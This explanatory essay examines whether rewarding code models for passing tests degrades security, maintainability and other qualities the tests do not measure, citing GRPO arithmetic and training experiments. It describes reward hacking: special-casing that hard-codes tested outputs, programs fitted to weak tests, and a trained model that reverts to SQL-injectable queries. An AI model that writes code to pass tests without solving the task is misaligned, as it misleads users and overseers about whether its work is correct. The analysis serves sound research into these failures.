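# Does training on passed tests make AI-written code worse in ways the tests do not check?

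## What the question asks, and what each answer predicts

Large language models now write a large share of new software. Developers train them to code partly by having them write programs, running tests on those programs, and making the models more likely to write programs like the ones that passed. The best models now score so high that tests hardly distinguish them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a much-cited set of bug-fixing tasks from real projects, though OpenAI had by then dropped the benchmark as contaminated. Code that passes can still be insecure, hard to change, or wrong on inputs that nobody tested. It is an open question whether test-based training causes such flaws or the models just cannot do better yet.

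The function below, a simplified sketch, checks a password at login.

```python
def verify_password(password, stored):
    if not is_usable(stored):
        return False
    return slow_hash_matches(password, stored)
```

Tests for such a function call it with a right password, a wrong password, and an account for which no password is valid (for example, because the owner signs in another way). They compare each result with the expected True or False. The sketch passes them all, but its timing is flawed. Hashing, which scrambles stored passwords to protect them, is slow on purpose, and a well-designed login page runs it even for usernames that do not exist, so that every refusal takes about equally long. The early `return False` skips that step, so an attacker who times the refusals can pick out accounts that exist and aim phishing at their owners. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports a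 leak of this kind in code for the web framework Django. The code was written by SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands, using Claude 4 Sonnet.

Such tests are not unusual. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 119 tasks, each with a secure solution and at least one insecure one. Both kinds of solution give the right outputs and so pass the ordinary tests, but only the secure one passes a further set of security tests, which also measure things like running time, memory access and damage to stored data. So somebody who thought of the timing leak could have written a test for it. It is much harder to see what test would catch a confusing structure.

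### What the tests leave out

Non-functional quality usually means the properties of code other than giving the right output. The current edition of the International Organization for Standardization's software quality standard, ISO/IEC 25010, lists nine characteristics of a product (ISO, 2023). Several, such as how well people can interact with the product, make little sense for a single function. Kadam keeps four for source code: correctness, maintainability, efficiency (running time and memory) and security. Maintainability, according to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010* summary, is how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify the product.

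Readability and reliability also matter here. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* that the standard does not define readability, but people who work with generated code care about it a great deal. Kadam leaves out reliability because researchers can rarely measure it on one function or one repository. Reliability includes sound error handling. A *swallowed exception* is an error that the code catches and hides, often by returning a default value, so that the program continues with wrong data.

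Some flaws that tests miss are wrong results. *Special-casing* means writing code that recognizes the tested inputs and returns the expected results without solving the general problem. This code is incorrect under ISO's definition, which requires accurate results for the product's users, because a test suite only samples the inputs those users will supply. *Over-editing* means changing more of a working program than the requested fix requires. It mostly makes the code harder to review and maintain.

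Researchers rely for much of this on a *static analyzer*, a tool that finds suspected flaws by reading code without running it. Analyzers are cheap to run and give consistent results, but they can miss a lot. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a check on code from the assistant GitHub Copilot. The analyzer CodeQL found the weakness being checked for in 18% of samples, while people reading the same code found it in 74%. The tools also affect what researchers study. In the 109 papers that Sun and colleagues reviewed, about a third of the attention went to security and 5% to reliability. They attribute this imbalance partly to what existing tools can measure.

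### From pretraining to the test-passing reward

A model that writes code has usually gone through several kinds of training, which *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes in detail. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text and code. It learns to continue code the way people write it, including their bad habits. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers the second model scores highly.

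The stage in dispute is *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program instead of a person scores the model's output. For code, that program is usually a test suite. The model writes code for a task, a computer runs the code against the tests and turns the result into a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A *test-passing reward* is a score that depends only on whether the code passes the tests or how many it passes.

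An early version of this reward carried little information. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a language model already pretrained on code with a reward of −1.0 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed any test and +1.0 for one that passed them all. Other researchers reward the share of tests passed. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) calls this pass rate "one of the most widely used rewards in RL for code".

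GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a common algorithm for this kind of training. It samples several answers to one task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its usual form, answer *i* with reward *rᵢ* gets the weight

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose three of eight programs pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.375. Training makes the three programs above that average more probable and the five below it less probable. The three passing programs get the same weight, even if one of them leaks usernames and another does not.

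For some years, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) was mainly a research technique. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) says that in 2025 it became the "de facto new major stage" of training at the laboratories. According to Karpathy, RLVR runs could go on much longer than fine-tuning and preference training because the rewards are objective and hard to game, and they took up computing power that the laboratories had meant for pretraining. Whether test suites fit that description of the rewards is part of the dispute. Tests are also the main reward for tasks well beyond small programming puzzles. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, lists running the code as the primary reward for writing programs from a description, resolving issues in real repositories and repairing bugs.

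### Neglect and degradation

The claim that test-based training makes code worse can mean *neglect*, where quality stays the same while correctness rises, or *degradation*, where quality falls below its level before the training. Suppose a model solves 40 tasks in 100 before training, and its code triggers six analyzer warnings per hundred lines. If it solves 70 after training, a warning rate that stays at six would be neglect, and a rise to nine would be degradation.

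Many arguments treat evidence of neglect as evidence of degradation, and some common measures make this mistake easy. One is the *functionality-security gap*, which Santos de Moura and colleagues take from earlier work. It is the percentage of a model's programs that work minus the percentage that both work and pass security tests. Suppose half of a model's working programs are insecure. If 40 programs in 100 work, the gap is 20 points. If training raises that number to 80 and half are still insecure, the gap doubles to 40 points, even though the insecure share of working programs hasn't changed and the model now writes twice as many programs that are both working and secure.

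The choice of programs can mislead in a similar way. Sun and colleagues note that most studies assess quality only in code that already works. A better model solves harder tasks, which may well need longer and messier code, so the average quality of its working programs can fall even if the way it writes code has not changed. Sun and colleagues avoided a version of this problem when they compared bug fixes from three models, by keeping only the issues that all three had solved. This made the comparison fairer but left only 17 of the 300 issues. Analyzers reported far more findings in the models' fixes for those issues than in the human fixes, but a comparison with people cannot show that training made a model's code worse. That requires a comparison with the same model before the training.

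### Three explanations and their predictions

The *capability gap* explanation is that models write flawed code because they cannot yet do better. To avoid the timing leak, a programmer has to know that timing attacks exist and notice that the login page relies on this function being slow. A model could lack that knowledge, or have it and lose track of the login page. In workshops held by Sun and colleagues, engineers complained that current models understand too little of the context in large codebases. If the capability gap fully explains the flaws, they should diminish as models improve, even if the reward stays the same.

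The *optimization artifact* explanation is that models could write better code, but test-based training has taught them flawed habits. Special-casing is the most natural candidate, since a program that hard-codes the expected answers earns the full reward. The link is less direct for other flaws, which training would reinforce only if they helped programs pass tests or occurred alongside something that did.

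The third explanation, *inherited habit*, is that models learn the flaws from human-written code or from training on human preferences, before or alongside test-based training. People also swallow exceptions and forget about timing attacks. Models were already writing insecure code before test-based training became a large stage. Kadam cites a study from GitHub Copilot's early days in which about 40% of 1,689 programs were vulnerable.

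Wordiness is one flaw that can be hard to assign to a single explanation. Kadam points to research on preference training which found that reward rose largely because answers got longer, so wordy code would be inherited from preference training. Other research found that a bias in GRPO lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. That would make wordiness an artifact of the optimization, though of the algorithm rather than the tests. Neither line of research studied code quality directly.

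Researchers can look for evidence in four places, one of which involves a *quality term*, a part added to the reward that scores non-functional quality. For example, *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses the reward *R* = *αR*_func + *βR*_sec, where *R*_func scores whether the code works, *R*_sec comes from a static analyzer for security, and *α* and *β* weight the two scores.

| Observation | Capability gap | Optimization artifact | Inherited habit |
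|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before and after test-based training | Quality holds, or rises with correctness | Quality falls, even on tasks the model could already solve | The flaw is there beforehand and changes little |
| A prompt that asks for quality | Little improvement, or programs that stop working | Marked improvement | Marked improvement |
| A quality term in the reward | Small gains, or gains at the cost of correctness | Quality recovers to at least its earlier level | Quality rises above its earlier level |
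| Larger and newer models | Flaws shrink | Flaws persist or grow as test-based training gets longer | Flaws persist in old and new models alike |

Comparing the quality of a model's code before and after training is the most informative test, because everything except the training can stay the same. If quality falls on tasks the model could already solve, neither a lack of ability nor habits inherited from the pretraining data explains the fall very well. If quality does not change, the result is consistent with both explanations, and distinguishing between them requires other evidence.

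Prompts can partly show whether a model is able to write careful code. If it does so when asked, it has the ability, at least for that flaw and that kind of task. This doesn't show that training suppressed the ability, because the model might have written careless code by default and careful code on request even before it was rewarded for passing tests. Evidence of suppression would have to show that the model's default code was better before that training.

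A failed prompt is even weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability to write better code. When Kadam allowed each model a single attempt, instructions to write good code raised the number of maintainability warnings for every model. Yet the models could apparently write better code. Kadam also had them write several programs per task and selected one using a ranking that relied on an analyzer. At equal cost, this matched or beat quality prompts in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, on measures that the ranking did not use. Prompts can also break working code. Sun and colleagues showed GPT-4o its own working fixes together with a security report and asked for safer versions, and only 2 of the 17 new fixes still worked.

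If adding a quality term to the reward improves the code, that result is also ambiguous. Reinforcement learning may have undone damage from earlier training, removed a habit learned from human code, or taught the model something it could not do before. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to know how good the model's code was at the start and how it changes after the same amount of training with only the tests as reward.

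Flaws that shrink from one model generation to the next would fit the capability gap, but they would also shrink if a laboratory had added a quality term without disclosing it. Flaws that grow would best fit the optimization artifact, especially if the growth began around 2025. The usual measure of the trend in correctness is *Pass@1*, the share of tasks on which a model's single attempt passes all tests.

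Different flaws may have different explanations. Special-casing could be an artifact, while the timing leak could come from a lack of knowledge. A single flaw can also have two causes. For example, a model might learn catch-all error handling from human code, and test-based training might then make it more frequent.

### Why the answer is hard to get

The decisive comparison needs two checkpoints (saved copies of a model), one from just before the test-based stage and one from just after, along with the reward that the laboratory used in between. Laboratories rarely publish the checkpoints or the reward, so outsiders mostly compare finished products, which differ in many ways at once. The flagship Qwen models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested were, in order, a 235-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, a 480-billion-parameter model that specializes in code and does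 not reason, and a 397-billion-parameter general model that does. DeepSeek's V3 and V3.2 differ less, since they are the same size and were both tested without reasoning, but a change in the code's security could still come from new training data, preference training or the reward. Comparing small and large models of the same generation has a similar problem, because they may have been trained differently.

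*Before They Can Solve* (2026) examines a related question, how much of a coding agent's performance comes from its pretrained model. Published scores don't isolate this, because each laboratory has its own recipe for the later stages of training. The study therefore fine-tuned three pretrained models with the same recipe, on the same data, for 1,000 steps each. Answering the question about tests requires the reverse, training one starting model with several different rewards. Researchers outside the laboratories can do this with models whose weights are public, though usually with far less training than a laboratory can do.

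## How a reward for passed tests can change traits the tests ignore

A reward for passing tests can make tidy, safe or readable code more or less common, even though it does not measure those traits. Simple arithmetic shows when this happens.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for one task and four of them pass all the tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the group's mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO weights each program by its *advantage*, which is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for a passing program and (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 for a failing one. One passing program may be ten tidy lines, and another may be forty lines with an unused import and an exception handler around all its code, but both get +1. GRPO also applies a program's advantage to every token in it (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025, *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*), so training reinforces the unused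 import along with the line that solves the problem.

A program that fails also gets the same reward, −1, whether it is tidy or messy. Training favours neither kind if both pass equally often, but if one passes more often, its share should grow, even though the reward doesn't measure tidiness.

### How an unscored trait spreads

The effect is easiest to calculate for reward-weighted resampling, a simpler procedure than GRPO. The model writes many programs, the trainer discards those that fail the tests, and the model learns to write each kind of program as often as it appears among the programs that passed.

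Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs catch all exceptions, and 55% of these pass the tests, compared with 50% of the rest. Then 165 of the 300 pass, as do 350 of the other 700. Keeping only the programs that pass raises the share that catch all exceptions from 30% to 32% (165 of 515).

In general, one round changes a trait's frequency by

change = covariance of trait and reward / mean reward,

where the trait counts as 1 if a program has it and 0 if not. Here the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.0105. Dividing by the mean reward of 0.515 gives 0.020, the two points by which the share rose. Biologists use the same relation, a form of the Price equation, to describe how selection changes an inherited trait.

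A small difference in pass rates compounds over repeated rounds. If the pass rates stay fixed, each round multiplies the odds of catch-all code by 55/50, or 1.1, so after twenty rounds the odds rise from 3:7 to nearly 3:1 and the share reaches about 74%. If the pass rates are equal, the expected share stays at 30%, though chance will move it a little in any finite sample. If the tests require the program to raise certain errors, catch-all code might pass only 40% of the time, and its share would then fall to 26% after one round and to about half a percent after twenty.

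The trait does not have to cause the program to pass. An exception handler might help because its default value happens to be the expected output. Or the model might tend to write handlers in the same programs where it takes care with unusual inputs, and those programs pass because of that care. The covariance between handlers and passing is the same either way, so training on passed tests can teach a habit that does nothing to pass them.

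The 74% depends heavily on the assumption that pass rates stay fixed. With one fixed set of programs, a second round would change nothing, because every program that survives the first already passes. Twenty rounds at 55% and 50% apply only if the model keeps being given new tasks, carries the habit over to them, and never improves. In real training, pass rates rise, and the gap between them must shrink as both approach 100%.

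GRPO also differs from resampling in that it takes small steps and makes failing programs less probable as well as making passing ones more probable. The weight each program gets, called its advantage, depends on how hard the task is. If only one program in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38, so training strongly reinforces whatever habits appear in that one success. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task has no effect on any trait.

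GRPO is also less prone to false associations caused by differences in task difficulty. Suppose catch-all handlers are more common on easy tasks but don't affect whether a program passes any given task. Resampling from the passing programs of all tasks together would make the handlers more common, because more of those programs come from easy tasks. GRPO removes this effect by subtracting the mean reward of the programs written for the same task. It would favor the handlers only if the five-point difference held among programs for the same task.

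The calculation also assumes that training can strengthen the trait without affecting others. Training cannot isolate a trait this way in a neural network, where changing one habit can alter others that the covariance does not measure. The formula can indicate the direction of change, but it predicts the size poorly.

### What decides the direction

Many flaws, such as undefined variables, make a program more likely to fail, so a reward for passing tests should also reduce those flaws. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this. DiffuCoder, a model that refines a whole program over several passes instead of writing it left to right, was trained with the score of the static analyzer Pylint as the only reward. It then solved 67.1% of the tasks in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, against 53.9% for the version rewarded for passing tests.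 On LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark, it led by only 15.5% to 14.9%. The qualities Pylint scores must overlap with those that make programs work. But the test reward stayed close to zero for much of the training, so Pylint's advantage may be mostly that it gave the model something to learn from.

Weak tests can reverse the covariance. An incomplete program passes if the suite misses the cases it gets wrong, and it's often easier to write than a full solution. *Themis*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, reports that 39.7% of the problems in TACO, a collection of competition problems used for this kind of training, had five tests or fewer. The original tests caught 89.3% of a set of deliberately wrong solutions, while tests generated by the paper's method caught up to 95.6%. The paper also describes "slow positives", which are correct but inefficient programs that pass because no test is large enough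 to expose them.

If tests are very weak, training may change hardly anything. Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 10,000 problems from a synthetic dataset. So many wrong programs passed the tests that the rewards quickly approached 1 and the advantages approached zero. The model's average benchmark score went from 57.2 to 56.7. With harder problems and better tests from the same dataset, it reached 58.8. Weak tests therefore do the most harm when some shortcuts pass but enough programs still fail for rewards to differ within the group.

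Leaving speed out of the reward can result in slower code than including it. *RLPF* (2026) compares two rewards on the same starting model, with the same data and random seed. When the reward covered only correctness, 36.6% of the model's correct programs failed to beat the baseline's running time, compared with 15.0% when the reward also covered performance. This is consistent with correctness training failing to improve speed, but without the starting model's figure, we can't rule out that it made speed worse.

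#### Partial credit

A reward can depend on the share of tests a program passes or only on whether it passes them all, and the choice matters most on hard tasks. If no program in a group passes every test, an all-or-nothing reward gives each one zero and the group has no effect on training. Partial credit ranks the failed programs, so training reinforces any trait that goes with a higher rank.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared partial credit with all-or-nothing rewards in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, and also trained one of them with RLOO, a related algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation. Each run had 768 steps, with 16 programs per problem, and only the reward differed within each comparison. Partial credit sometimes sped up early learning but did not produce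 better models. Its effect on pass@1, relative to the all-or-nothing runs, ranged from +0.3 to −2.2 percentage points. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts passed was about 2 points lower in all four comparisons.

Their explanation applies directly to traits the tests do not score. One task asked for a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. One program multiplied everything into one enormous number and then divided, and it passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program took a more promising approach but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. Partial credit therefore gave the first program the larger advantage, even though its approach was a dead end.

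Li and colleagues measured how common this was in 392 tasks for which the model had not yet produced a fully correct program. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed attempt with a correct solution and label the type of error. They counted an attempt as helpful if a small fix would repair it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was inefficient or was fitted to the tests. The model had written both kinds of attempt in 318 tasks. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best harmful attempt passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 tasks (57.4%), training reinforced at least one harmful attempt while discouraging a helpful one.

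This is good evidence that partial credit can reinforce bad approaches during training, though another language model decided which approaches were bad. It does not show that the finished models wrote lower-quality code, because Li and colleagues compared their pass rates, not the length, structure or error handling of their code. The pass rates were nearly the same under both rewards, so a difference in code quality could have gone unnoticed.

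Some forms of partial credit favour hiding errors more directly. CodeRL's reward penalized a crash more heavily than a failed test, so a program could improve its score by catching the exception and returning a wrong answer. Under a plain pass rate, catching the exception improves the score only if the returned value is correct for some test, or if the crash would have stopped the remaining tests from running.

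#### Tests of error behaviour

A few tests may be enough to reverse the trend. In the earlier example, catch-all programs pass 55% of the time and the others pass 50%. If the tests in one task out of ten require an error to surface, catch-all programs always fail those tasks, while the others still pass half of them. The overall pass rate of catch-all programs then falls to 0.9 × 55% = 49.5%, just under the 50% of the others, and the share of catch-all programs begins to shrink.

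Training sets built from programming competitions are unlikely to contain even that many. In a competition problem, the input is guaranteed to follow stated rules, and the program only has to print the right answer. Ye and colleagues' method discards any generated input that breaks those rules. This makes sense for judging solutions, but even their improved tests therefore never check what a program does with invalid input.

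Tests of extreme inputs do not necessarily check whether code hides errors. In *TAROT*, Park, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote four tiers of tests for each of about 15,000 Python problems: basic, intermediate, complex and edge. The reward is a weighted sum of the pass rates in the tiers, so a trainer can put more weight on the edge cases, which mostly check boundary conditions. This should discourage code that breaks on, for example, the largest permitted input. It does not discourage code that hides an error if the reference solution never raises one.

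#### The penalty for drifting

Many versions of this training include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities, multiplied by a weight *β*. In the ideal case, where training finds the exact optimum for one task, each program's new probability is proportional to

starting probability × exp(*r* / *β*).

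In the catch-all example, the share rises from 30% to 31% with *β* = 1. As *β* approaches zero, the share approaches 32%, the same as after one round of resampling, because the model then writes only passing programs and otherwise keeps its starting proportions. If programs with and without a catch-all passed equally often, the share would stay at exactly 30% for any *β*. So the penalty limits how far a trait moves but does not change the direction. It also pulls back a trait that has drifted by chance, because the drift increases the penalty without increasing the reward.

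Researchers often leave the penalty out or make it tiny. Li and colleagues and Ye and colleagues used none, and Robeyns and Aitchison set *β* to 0.001. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the reasoning in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. In training on human preferences, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the learned reward is accurate. A rule-based check is accurate beyond those answers too, so the penalty seems unnecessary. This reasoning is convincing for a mathematics problem with one correct answer, but less so for code. A thin test suite can become less accurate as the model finds programs the test writer did not expect, and it does not measure style.

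### The length bias in GRPO

In the cases so far, an unscored trait changed only if it was linked with passing. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO's formula can also change one trait, length, without such a link. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A passing answer with an advantage of +1 contributes 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long but only 0.0025 per token if it is 400 tokens long, so training reinforces short passing answers more strongly than long ones. A failing answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token at 100 tokens but only −0.0025 at 400, so training discourages long failures less than short ones.

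To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with ordinary GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by length or by the standard deviation. Under both, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Under ordinary GRPO, answers kept growing after the reward levelled off, and wrong answers ended up much longer than under Dr. GRPO. They also found the division by length in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula does not include it.

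Other work mostly agrees on the mechanism but not on how much it matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than models trained on correct answers alone. On 100 school mathematics problems, *R²PO* (2026) reports that wrong answers averaged 295 tokens under GRPO, 5% more than the base model's 281, while correct answers stayed at about 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias is "not very significant" in GRPO, because passing and failing answers roughly balance, but is much stronger in a variant called GSPO. Another variant, DAPO, gives every token the same weight, according to *λ-GRPO* (2025). The amount of bias in a commercial model therefore depends on its training algorithm, which the developer may not have disclosed.

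These measurements cover the length of whole answers to mathematics problems. An answer to a programming task usually contains reasoning followed by code, and the reasoning can grow while the code stays the same length. Kadam wrote in the October 2026 review that, as far as he knew, nobody had directly measured whether wordy reasoning leads to wordy code.

Two experiments measured code length, but they compared two kinds of training rather than code from before and after GRPO. In *Option-GRPO*, Kadam (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to use 12 unfamiliar programming libraries, once with ordinary GRPO and once with a method that builds programs from common sequences of library calls. The second method's code was 27% shorter, made 34.7% fewer library calls and passed more often (61.4% against 52.7%). That method restricts which library functions the model can call while writing one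 of those sequences, so it could have shortened the code even if ordinary GRPO had never lengthened it. Robeyns and Aitchison likewise found that code was shorter on average with a quality term in the reward than without one. Isolating GRPO's effect would require counting only the lines of code, before and after training, on the same tasks.

This bias may not explain wordy code that passes its tests, because the formula favours short answers among those that pass. A model writes its program before the tests run, so a habit of writing long answers, learned from failures, might carry over to programs that pass, but nobody has shown this for code.

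### Judges who prefer long answers

Preference training could produce the same traits more directly. Tests check only a program's behavior, so training on them makes exception handlers more common only if handlers correlate with passing. A person or model comparing two programs can read the code and favor one because it has a handler. The covariance rule still applies, with the judge's score in place of the test result, and the covariance could well be larger.

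Fairly strong evidence suggests that judges favour longer answers. Kadam's review cites research on preference training that attributes the growth in answer length to the reward models, and adds that language models acting as judges also have a length bias. *λ-GRPO* cites a finding that the preference data itself often favours longer answers. It seems plausible that judges also favour code that looks careful, with a check on every argument and an error handler around every call. But the research on length does not establish this, and a judge who knows the programming language well might give such code a lower score.

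The two causes are hard to separate in a finished model because most models go through both, one after the other. Liu and colleagues gave mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and found that it already stopped to re-examine its own work before reinforcement learning began. Many researchers had credited reinforcement learning with teaching DeepSeek-R1-Zero to do this. A coding habit noticed after test-based training could also have been present before it.

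Researchers can separate the effects of test rewards from those of preference training by skipping preference training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and others have done the same at small scale. If catch-all handlers or wordy code become more common as a base model is trained with only test results as its reward, preference training cannot be the cause. If they appear only in models that also learned from judges, the tests are a less likely cause.

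Another check takes less compute because it requires no training. Researchers can take the model from just before the test-based stage, have it write many programs for each task, and compare the pass rates of programs with and without the trait within each task. If programs with catch-all handlers pass no more often than the others, a reward for passing tests has no obvious way to make the handlers more common. If they pass even a few percentage points more often, the tests would be a plausible cause, and adding tests of error behaviour should then reduce the habit. Such tests should also reduce a habit that came from judges, but that habit would not have grown under the original tests.

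GRPO's bias should lengthen failing answers and, if anything, shorten passing ones, whereas a judge's preference for long answers should lengthen both. Measuring the length of reasoning and code separately, for both passing and failing answers, would make it much easier to tell these two causes apart.

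## Training experiments that add code quality to the test reward

Several experiments have added a quality term to the reward, and small models learned to write better code from it. That improvement doesn't show that training on tests had made their code worse, because showing that requires comparing the same model before and after training on tests alone. One experiment that made this comparison found severe damage to quality in one kind of code and almost none in another.

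### A quality score in the reward

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models with GRPO: Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and OLMo 2 (1 billion). They found the problems in standard benchmarks too simple to separate good code from bad, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones and trained on 200 of these. Each problem came with tests, an ideal solution and poor starter code for the model to improve. One starter program adds up the priorities of a list of tasks, but also hashes every category name for no reason and opens a log file it never closes.

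To score the answers, they combined existing tools, such as Pylint and the security checker Bandit, with checks of their own, for example for exception handlers that catch too much. Each finding has a weight that depends on its severity: 0.5 for a remark, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If *W* is the sum of these weights, the quality score is

*r*_quality = 1 / (1 + *W*).

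A file with two low findings and one medium finding has *W* = 1 + 1 + 2.5 = 4.5, so it scores 1/5.5, or 0.18. Fixing the medium finding raises the score to 0.33, and fixing all three raises it to 1. The full reward is

*r* = 0.2 *r*_format + 0.3 *r*_correct + 0.5 *r*_quality,

where *r*_format scores whether the answer contains one well-formed block of code and *r*_correct is the share of tests passed.

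These weights heavily favour tidiness. A program that passes every test but has one low finding earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75, slightly less than a program that passes only a fifth of the tests but has no findings, which earns 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.5 = 0.76.

As a control, Robeyns and Aitchison trained each model without the quality term. The final scores on held-out problems were:

| Model | Quality, without the term | Quality, with the term | Correctness, without the term | Correctness, with the term |
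|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Code quality was higher with the quality term in all three models, and Qwen also passed more tests. OLMo's correctness was more than a quarter lower, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that quality improved "without any degradation" in correctness. OLMo is the smallest of the three, and with these reward weights a weak model may earn more reward by improving the quality of its code than by making it correct, though the paper does not test this explanation. The paper also reports no repeated runs, so a difference as small as Llama's 0.008 in correctness may be due to chance.

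A better score could just mean that the model had learned to satisfy the analyzers. To check, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people 159 pairs of solutions from the two versions of Qwen, in random order and without saying which was which. People preferred the solution from the quality-trained version in 78.6% of the pairs (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). So readers could see the improvement, although the study did not ask them to check whether the code worked. The improvement was uneven. One of the quality-trained programs printed in the paper computes an MD5 hash of its input and never uses the hash, and another silently skips any input that is not an integer.

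The experiment shows that these models could write better code than they did when trained on the test reward alone. It is harder to tell whether training on tests had made their code worse. The paper's tables give no scores from before training, and it plots the course of training only for Qwen. Its results are as consistent with tests-only training leaving quality unchanged as with lowering it.

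### The same models before and after training on tests

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder in three sizes (0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) with PPO under three rewards: the share of tests passed, a quality score, and a weighted average of the two. The quality score is 1 if a detector finds no flaw in the program and 0 otherwise. They also measured the untrained models.

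The experiments used three benchmarks, each with its own training tasks. In SafeSQL, a careless program allows SQL injection. If it pastes a user's input into the text of a database query, an attacker can enter database commands that the program will run. A safe program uses a *parameterized query*, which has placeholders in the text and receives the input separately. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 kinds of security weakness. APPS+ consists of algorithmic problems, and its measure of maintainability is the type checker MyPy, which counts even a missing type annotation as a flaw.

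The results for the 7-billion-parameter model, as percentages of the test tasks, were:

| Benchmark | Reward | Program works | No flaw found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL (85 tasks) | Untrained | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 |
| | Tests | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| | Quality | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 |
| | Tests and quality | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 |
| SecCodePLT+ (164 tasks) | Untrained | 29.9 | 39.0 | 11.0 |
| | Tests | 78.0 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
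| | Quality | 34.1 | 83.5 | 28.7 |
| | Tests and quality | 75.6 | 82.9 | 61.6 |
| APPS+ (519 tasks) | Untrained | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| | Tests | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| | Quality | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| | Tests and quality | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

After training on tests alone, the model wrote almost no safe code on SafeSQL. The detector found no flaw in 75 of the 85 programs before training and in only 5 afterwards. The share of programs with no detected flaw also fell for the smaller models, from 45.9% to 8.2% at 3 billion parameters and from 54.1% to 4.7% at 0.5 billion.

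Harder tasks cannot explain this. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote a working program with no detected flaw for 50 tasks. After training, it did so for 3, and only 11 of its 85 programs failed the tests. So on at least 36 of those 50 tasks, it must have gone from writing a working program with no detected flaw to writing a working program with a detected flaw.

A lack of ability does not explain this degradation, since the model was already writing safe queries for most tasks. When the reward included both tests and code quality, none of its 73 working programs had detected flaws.

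The results on the other two benchmarks look much more like neglect, at least for the largest model. On SecCodePLT+, its number of working programs rose from 49 to 128, while the share of them without a detected flaw stayed at 37%. On APPS+, that share stayed at 18%. The smaller models did get worse on SecCodePLT+, where the share fell from 39% to 27% at 3 billion parameters and from 29% to 12% at 0.5 billion. But the smallest model had only 21 working programs before training, and the newly solved tasks may be harder to solve securely.

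#### Why one flaw spread and another did not

Type annotations do not normally change what a Python program outputs, so programs with them should pass the tests about as often as programs without them. That fits the flat result on APPS+.

The two ways of building a query may well differ in how often they pass the tests. A user's input arrives as text, and a parameterized query sends it to the database as text unless the program converts it first. In some comparisons, the database then treats a number and a piece of text as different kinds of value and returns the wrong rows. Pasting the input into the query avoids that problem. This is a guess at the cause, but one of the examples that Yao and colleagues print is consistent with it. In that example, the model trained on both rewards used a parameterized query and explicitly converted the price to a number. Comparing the pass rates of the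 two kinds of query in the untrained model's output would be an easy way to test the guess.

Chance drift is a less likely cause, because three models with different starting points all moved a long way in the same direction. Habits learned from human code probably contributed too, since people have written a great deal of code that pastes input into queries, and the models already did this some of the time. Training on tests then seems to have made this bad habit nearly universal.

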